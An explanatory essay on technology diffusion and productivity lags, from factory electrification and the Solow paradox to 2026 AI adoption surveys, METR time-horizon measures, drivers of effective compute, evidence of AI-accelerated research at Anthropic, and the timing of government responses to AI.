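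By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, yet some engineers still defended group drive in 1926. Unit drive required motors with five to seven times the total capacity that group drive did, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. David and Wright attribute more of the delay to existing factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. If factories last 40 years and only new ones adopt a better layout, the layout takes 20 years to reach half of all factories, however good the motors become. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper after about 1914, and high investment in the 1920s paid for many new plants.

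Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour, choose workers carefully and keep them. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups, which suggests a common cause, but higher wages affected all of them too. David and Wright also found that industries that electrified more got more output from their capital, and that this relationship strengthened during the decade. This is better evidence that electricity contributed, though it does not show how much of the gain it caused.

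### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, even though computer chips had improved enormously. The economist Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, which generate electricity. Growth in output per hour rose to about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004, then fell to about 1.3% over the next decade.

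Economists offered three main explanations for the long wait, one of which was mismeasurement. Statisticians had trouble adjusting computer prices for quality, and many computers went to banks, insurers and other services whose output is hard to measure. For example, the statistics may not count the convenience of a cash machine that works all night as extra output. Mismeasurement alone does not explain why growth rose in 1995, unless the errors suddenly became smaller.

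Another explanation was that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter. In standard growth accounting, an input's contribution to growth is its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. If computers earn 0.5% of income and their stock grows by 30% a year, they add 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. At 2% of income, the same growth rate adds 0.6 points. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel made this argument in 1994, when computers were about 2% of business capital. In 2000 they attributed about two-thirds of the productivity speed-up in the late 1990s to the use of information technology and the production of computers.

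The last explanation was that firms needed time to reorganise. A shop that computerises its tills saves a little work at the counter. It can save much more if each sale automatically triggers an order to the warehouse, but the warehouse and suppliers have to change their systems too.

All three explanations can be true at once, and none of them gives a reliable date for the productivity gain. By 1995 the number of components on a chip had doubled about 20 times since Moore's forecast. The gain began 24 years after the first commercial microprocessor, released in 1971, and more than 40 years after the first commercial computers. With factory electricity, the productivity surge began about 37 years after Edison's first sales. Faster productivity growth also ended while chips were still improving, which suggests that much of the gain came from a reorganisation that firms could make only once.

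### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from the way statisticians count investment. They count a computer as an investment when a firm buys it, but if the firm's staff then spend a year redesigning their work around it, statisticians usually count the wages as a cost and miss the value of what the staff created. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this makes productivity growth look too low in the early years of a major technology and too high later.

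A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the firm's work. The new methods then add $500,000 a year to output.

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Total output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0 million | – | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
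| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $10.5 million | – | $10.5 million | $105,000 |

Measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve, falling by 10% and then rising by almost 17%. Total output, including the investment, never falls and rises by only 5%. Even that 5% overstates the gain in efficiency, because the firm spent $2 million to get it and earns a 25% yearly return on that money. Statisticians who do not count the investment will credit the whole gain to better technology.

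Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital combined. Their adjustment, mainly for investment connected with software, put American productivity 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Adjusted productivity therefore grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the official figure between those dates, a meaningful difference but too small to explain the slowdown after 2004.

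The J-curve can also make a failing technology look promising. If the redesign in the example had produced nothing, measured productivity in the first two years would have been the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment from stock market values, on the theory that investors pay for assets missing from a firm's accounts. During a bubble, that method would count investors' mistakes as useful capital. In 2018, before chatbots became widespread, they found that the effect of AI-related investment was small but growing.

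### Adoption lags across countries

Technology also takes time to reach other countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention. A later working paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, added newer computing and energy technologies and found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies in 139 countries. It also found that lags had become shorter over time. Some of that decline may reflect how recent the newer technologies are, because one invented in 1990 cannot yet have a lag of 50 years.

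These averages measure when a technology arrives in a country, not how widely people use it there. In *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) examined the two separately for 25 major technologies. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted a technology, but falling further behind in how much they eventually used it. The newer working paper puts intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of that in advanced ones.

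AI chatbots reached users in most countries within months of their release, so the average arrival lag of more than 40 years is a poor guide to their spread. The difference in intensity of use may be a better guide. Both studies of lags also have the same selection problem as other technology histories.

### AI use and productivity in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until autumn 2025 it asked only about use in "producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, reports that use on that measure rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, doubling about every 18 months. In November the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 17%.

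The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the 70% jump in reported US adoption within weeks to the new wording, which covers marketing, administration and finance as well as production. In Europe, only about 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production. Joining the two US series would wrongly suggest that adoption itself had risen by 70%.

On the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate it would double in a little over two years, much slower than the seven-month doubling that O'Neill and colleagues report for the tasks AI can complete. However, the share cannot exceed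 100%, so its growth must eventually slow even if AI spreads successfully.

Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because they count something different.

| Who or what the survey counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, any business function, around the end of 2025 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees, 2026 | 37% |
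| US individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | about 41% |
| US firms whose senior executives answered, around the end of 2025 | 78% |

The first two figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the third from the Census Bureau, and the fourth from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The last comes from a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, as described by the Japanese outlet @IT in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). Those executives averaged about 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

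In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued that business adoption was levelling off. It estimated that the share of American workers at firms using AI in production had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Another survey it cited found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% in three months. The Census figures for 2026 show slow growth, so the decline looks more like survey noise than the start of a lasting fall in use.

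Few firms report large effects so far. In the executives' survey, 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the previous three years, and the average gain in sales per employee from AI was 0.29%. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, or 2.3% in the United States, though 60% expected no effect. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* also describes a gap between the use of AI and its effect on earnings. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

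Many small firms use AI but have not rebuilt their work around it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on 2,473 firms whose owners had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The owners had chosen to take a business course, so they are probably keener on new methods than most owners.

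Software development shows how a large gain in one task can have a small effect on the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the overall gain, helps to explain the difference. If coding had taken about 36% of the time, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else unchanged would raise releases by 30%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because the rest of the time goes on tasks such as deciding what to build, checking it and fixing faults. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 180% figure is the upper end of the estimates.

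Overall American productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

We can learn very little from a single quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, and the bureau later revised it to 2.1%. For the third quarter of 2025, it had initially reported 4.9%. The longer average is steadier, but it begins three years before ChatGPT's release and includes the pandemic. If the executives are right that AI added 0.29% to sales per employee over three years, it contributed about 0.1 percentage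 points a year, which would explain only a small part of the 0.7-point improvement. Their forecast for the United States implies almost 0.8 points a year, more than half the rise that began in 1995. A gain of that size should show up in the national figures by the end of the decade.

### The argument over "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They distinguished three stages, which were progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and argued that each has its own limits on how fast it can go. A better model may be ready in months, but a hospital still has to test it, decide who is responsible for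 its mistakes and change how its staff work. They were sceptical of figures that showed generative AI spreading faster than the personal computer. In one 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did. Most users already have the phone or computer they need, and the supplier can give all of them a better model overnight, whereas a factory in 1900 had to replace its motor to get a better one. AI can also do part of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, converting old files or training staff. New firms can design their work around AI from the start, much as new factories were the first to take full advantage of unit drive.

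The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. AI has spread quickly to individuals because they need no new machines to use it, but few firms have changed much, and those that use it report small gains. Firms still need to reorganise, and the same need held back factories that had already bought electric motors.

The outcome depends largely on whether AI can take over the surrounding work. In the software example, if AI also doubled the speed of everything other than coding, releases would rise by about 120% instead of 30%. Current models are much better at long tasks than those of 2024 and 2025, when much of the evidence on firms was collected, so the figures may understate what firms could do now. More releases would still have limited value if users did not want them, and the lack of a rise in downloads suggests this could happen. AI companies may be an exception to slow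 diffusion, since they can use their own models in research without waiting for customers to change.

The earlier delays give only a wide range of dates for AI's economic effect. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the effect would arrive in 2046 if the delay matched the microprocessor's, and in 2059 if it matched factory electricity's. If AI halves the time firms need to reorganise, the range becomes roughly 2034 to 2041. Two cases are too few to establish a normal delay, and counting from an earlier advance in AI would make all these dates earlier.

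Slow diffusion gives officials more time to prepare for effects that depend on millions of users, such as changes in employment or tax revenue, but not for harm that a single capable user can cause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation broke the government's encryption standard with just one machine, and an attacker with a powerful AI model would not have to wait for businesses to adopt it.

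## Testing whether AI's progress fits the earlier curves

Progress in chips can be measured by counting components, and progress in solar panels by their price. AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers had to invent one before they could plot a trend. The choice of measure matters as much as it did for chips, where transistor counts kept rising long after clock speeds levelled off.

### How METR measures a time horizon

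METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long skilled people take. METR combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest are single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

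METR timed people with relevant expertise on these tasks and recorded which ones each model completed. It then fitted a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These estimates imply a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about seven minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about seven seconds. The 99% figure is extrapolated far beyond the two estimates, but it supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*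 that a 50% threshold is a poor measure of reliability.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them all, they involve no other people, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also considers METR's sample of human workers too small and biased. If those workers all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. The error would distort the doubling time only if it differed between short and long tasks.

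The doubling time depends heavily on the year the series starts. The table uses METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026.

| Start of series | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 330-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,100-fold |

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revision, forecasts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It links the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers could increase their spending on it rapidly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but not once it became a large part. Similarly, Moore predicted in 1975 that chips would improve more slowly once designers had used up the wasted space on them.

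METR's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest models precisely. METR needs tasks that a model usually fails to locate its 50% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest METR had. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for that model, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval covers 3.7 doublings, or between 11 months and two years of progress at METR's own rates. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because a few successes or failures on the longest ones can change the result substantially.

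### Measures that bend at different times

Other benchmarks, or standard tests, also stop being useful for measuring progress once models reach the top scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that this often happens within two years of a leading benchmark's release. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assigns each model an ability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and assumes that a model's score is a logistic function of the difference between the two. It uses the scores of models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark to put the two benchmarks on a common scale.

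Suppose a model scores 50% on an old benchmark and 12% on a harder new one whose curve is equally steep. Epoch can then estimate that a later model scoring 50% on the new benchmark would score about 88% on the old one, without running that test. This lets Epoch compare models released years apart.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
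| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

Epoch found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 it has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year. The Russian outlet iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

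A steady rise in index points implies exponential progress only if each extra point multiplies something else, such as the length of task a model can complete, by a constant factor. The scale has no natural zero, so percentage differences between scores, such as the 19% between 126 and 150, have no useful meaning.

OpenAI published a third measure in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity in models scoring below 0.8. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,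 almost three years later, and then improved sharply.

Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't capture the reasoning methods that produced much of the progress in between. OpenAI also admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Even so, an analyst could use these measures to argue for a change of pace in 2024, steady progress since then, or a change of pace in 2026. Anyone who claims that AI improves at a steady exponential rate therefore has to specify the measure and the starting date.

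### How far ahead the horizon can be projected

METR's horizon series covers about seven years. Its estimates for the best model available each March were 2 seconds in 2019 and 2020, 9 seconds in 2021, 36 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023 and 2024, an hour in 2025 and 12 hours in 2026. The earliest values come from an older version of the tests. On average, the horizon grew 4.2-fold a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 860 hours by March 2029, or five months of full-time work.

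Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors gives the uncertainty of that projection. With seven yearly changes and a forecast three years ahead, the variance of the error is K² × (3 + 9/7), where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. K is large here, about 1.1, because the horizon hardly moved in two of the years and grew more than tenfold in two others. Some of this unevenness comes from release dates, since launching a model in April instead of March shifts a large gain into the next year, so the table also includes smaller values of K.

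| Yearly shock (K) | Margin of error | 95% range for March 2029, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15, as for solar modules | 2.1 | 10 weeks to 11 months |
| 0.40, as for technologies improving by about 40% a year | 7.6 | 3 weeks to 3 years |
| 1.1, as in the horizon's own record | about 240 | half a day to 100 years |

The bottom row includes horizons below the 2026 level, which makes no sense for a record that can only rise. But even the middle row ranges from the length of a short project to that of a doctorate, and it ignores the uncertainty in the 12-hour starting value. The choice of starting year has an effect of similar size. Starting from 12 hours in 2026, a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of 14 weeks by 2029, while a doubling time of 89 days gives 30 years.

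Forecasts one year ahead are much more useful. With a K of 0.40, their margin is a little under three. An official could reasonably use the trend to plan for next year's models, but not for those of 2029.

### Spending, chips and algorithms

Because the horizon's record is short, it is more important to know what drives the growth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates three causes that multiply together to give the yearly growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing that would be needed to get the same result without better algorithms.

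| Driver | Growth a year | Share of total growth | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 2.5-fold | 38% | Revenue and investors' money |
| Computing per dollar | 1.5-fold | 17% | Physics and the cost of making chips |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 45% | New ideas and the computing needed to test them |

The product is about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They also cite work that puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at sixfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gave a total of more than 30-fold a year by including an informal estimate from Anthropic for improvements made after the main training, such as better use of tools. The shares in the table are calculated with logarithms because the causes multiply.

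Spending is the driver that most clearly cannot keep growing at its recent rate. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for a decade would multiply it about 9,500 times, so even $100 billion would become $950 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. This growth could continue for a few years if revenue keeps up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

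Much of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing so fast once it accounts for most of the revenue.

If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from 3.4 months to 5.5. Better chips can probably contribute for some years, though transistors are shrinking more slowly than they used to and the gains from specialised designs are partly one-off. Algorithmic progress isn't near any known physical limit, but researchers must find new ideas and test them on expensive hardware. A shortage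 of good training text could also slow progress, although Genewein and colleagues think models may be able to learn from data they generate themselves.

If effective compute has grown about tenfold a year while Epoch's index rose 14 points a year, each 14-point gain has required roughly ten times as much effective compute as the last. If effective compute grew only 4.5-fold a year, the same relationship would produce about 9 points a year. The index's steady rise therefore depends on inputs that keep growing exponentially.

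### Benchmarks and developers' own work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who was early to forecast the fall in solar prices, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He made the case in September 2026 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and extended it in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does their own staff's work.

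METR has no reliable horizons for the newest models, so Naam used estimates based on their scores on Epoch's index. These gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. He calculated that this was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 177 times that in Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when he matched the estimates to the models the companies had measured. For *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, the ratios were 111 and 114.

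OpenAI's figures support his claim that reliability is low. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded without help.

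| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic curve, drawn through the middle of these two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 50% horizon therefore doubled every five months, well within the range of METR's doubling times. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve drawn through two points is rough, and the 80% values lie far outside the data. But the calculation suggests that Naam is right that reliability is improving slowly, while OpenAI's agents have improved at roughly the benchmark pace on tasks they complete half the time.

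Much of the 133-fold gap probably comes from the extrapolation rather than from the difference between tests and real work. In February, METR measured an 80% horizon of about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, only five times Naam's figure for OpenAI. To reach the extrapolated 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks, faster than any rate METR has reported. Naam's comparison is therefore strong evidence against the extrapolation but weaker evidence against METR's measurements.

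Naam answers three objections. The first is that Epoch's index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied. He uses little of Anthropic's data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The third is that some of the test tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon would look very short even for a capable model.

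An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that appears complete can contain errors that take people a long time to fix. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, in which case the success rates understate the agents' progress.

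### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, so AI would not be the first technology to help improve itself. Computers took over calculation and layout, but chip makers still needed far more researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate. AI could differ by doing the researchers' work, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

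The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and conducted about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

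METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it, which METR considered very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make fully independent contributions.

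Epoch's public index shows no comparable acceleration. One reason is that METR included unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Another is that Epoch tracks the best score from any company, so a developer can speed up while catching up with its rivals and leave the overall trend unchanged. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

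Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders had the same trouble with internet traffic figures in the 1990s. METR is a better source than UUNET was because it does not sell AI or accept payment for its evaluations, although it depends on companies for access. A real acceleration can also be brief, as it was for internet traffic in 1995 and 1996.

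METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR later judged that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then raised its estimate of its pace of progress from at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5.

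After METR published its findings, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own but that the size of the speed-up was hard to state exactly. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and promised a report on the company's own analysis. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

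### How much faster researchers would have to work

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws stronger conclusions. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. The company had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

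Cotra then works out what doubled progress implies about researchers. Better algorithms are only part of progress, so if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, algorithms must improve at more than twice the old rate to double the total. If they had been improving three- to sixfold a year, their growth rate, measured in logarithms, has to rise by a factor of about 3. She allows for a range of 2 to 3.

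Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of improvement depends on the square root of each. Improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast without more computing power would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The result depends heavily on the exponent assumed for labour. A threefold improvement requires about 5 times as much labour if the exponent is 0.7, and about 39 times as much if it is 0.3. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in their own productivity in informal polls, but METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. A 10-fold increase is possible, but the agreement between the two figures does little to confirm it.

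Other evidence points to smaller gains. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. At OpenAI, the median researcher in a survey would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If the remaining 60% with agents would do as well as the full team without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. This estimate is far below 10, though it comes from a hypothetical choice at a different company.

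Direct tests on research problems have produced modest results too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an entry that was already highly tuned. The best two models increased its speed by about 1% and 1.5%, compared with the roughly 4% that $10,000 would have produced at the human rate. METR published the results in July 2026, so they do not cover the unreleased models behind Anthropic's later results.

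### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra argues that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But AI can speed up research without starting such a process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

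In the earlier model of chip research, the growth rate was proportional to the number of researchers times A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology. If AI does most of the research and its effective labour rises in proportion to A^φ, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(φ−β). Progress then accelerates if φ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if φ is smaller, unless people add more researchers or computing power.

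Small changes in doubling time have large effects over many doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, any number of doublings takes less than 40 months in total. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and note that real systems meet limits long before growth becomes infinite. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the tenth takes more than nine months.

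In his September article, Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He pointed to diminishing returns, the exponentially growing resources needed to keep up the pace, and the lack of visible acceleration. METR's findings weaken the third argument, at least for Anthropic, but not the first two. METR saw no major limit on algorithms, computing or data in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the limits several times during the study.

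OpenAI's experience is more mixed. Its perplexity scores improved steeply in 2026, but it credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. According to iXBT, staff who worked on safety and the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind its recent models, while some pretraining specialists had developed ideas jointly with an agent. Pachocki nevertheless thinks AI-driven research could bring a surge of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

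The clearest evidence of self-sustaining feedback would be progress that kept accelerating while spending, staff numbers and computing power grew no faster than before. METR found that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which meets part of that condition for one company over about one year.

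## Dating the institutional response to AI

If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, an institution that takes a year to respond falls 1.7 to 3 doublings behind. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he knows the technology well but has a commercial interest in how governments regulate it.

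### Government action since ChatGPT

The table counts from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made the recent progress of AI obvious to the public. It could also reasonably start in May 2018, when OpenAI published data showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. Counting from then would add 54 months to each row.

| Action | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4 months each | Force |
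|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain sets aside £100 million for an AI taskforce | April 2023 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | Public money |
| China's rules on generative AI take effect | August 2023 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | Binding |
| US executive order requires reports on large models | October 2023 | 11 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Binding |
| Bletchley summit; Britain and the US announce safety institutes | November 2023 | 11 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Voluntary testing |
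| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 | 2.9 | 5 | Binding in stages |
| President Trump revokes the 2023 order | January 2025 | 26 | 3.7 | 6.5 | Removes a duty |
| California enacts SB 53 | September 2025 | 34 | 4.9 | 8.5 | Binding from 2026 |
| EU postpones duties for high-risk systems | July 2026 | 44 | 6.3 | 11 | Delays a duty |
| European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 44 | 6.3 | 11 | Binding |
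| White House accord; US–China dialogue | September 2026 | 46 | 6.6 | 11.5 | Voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 49 | 7 | 12.3 | Binding |
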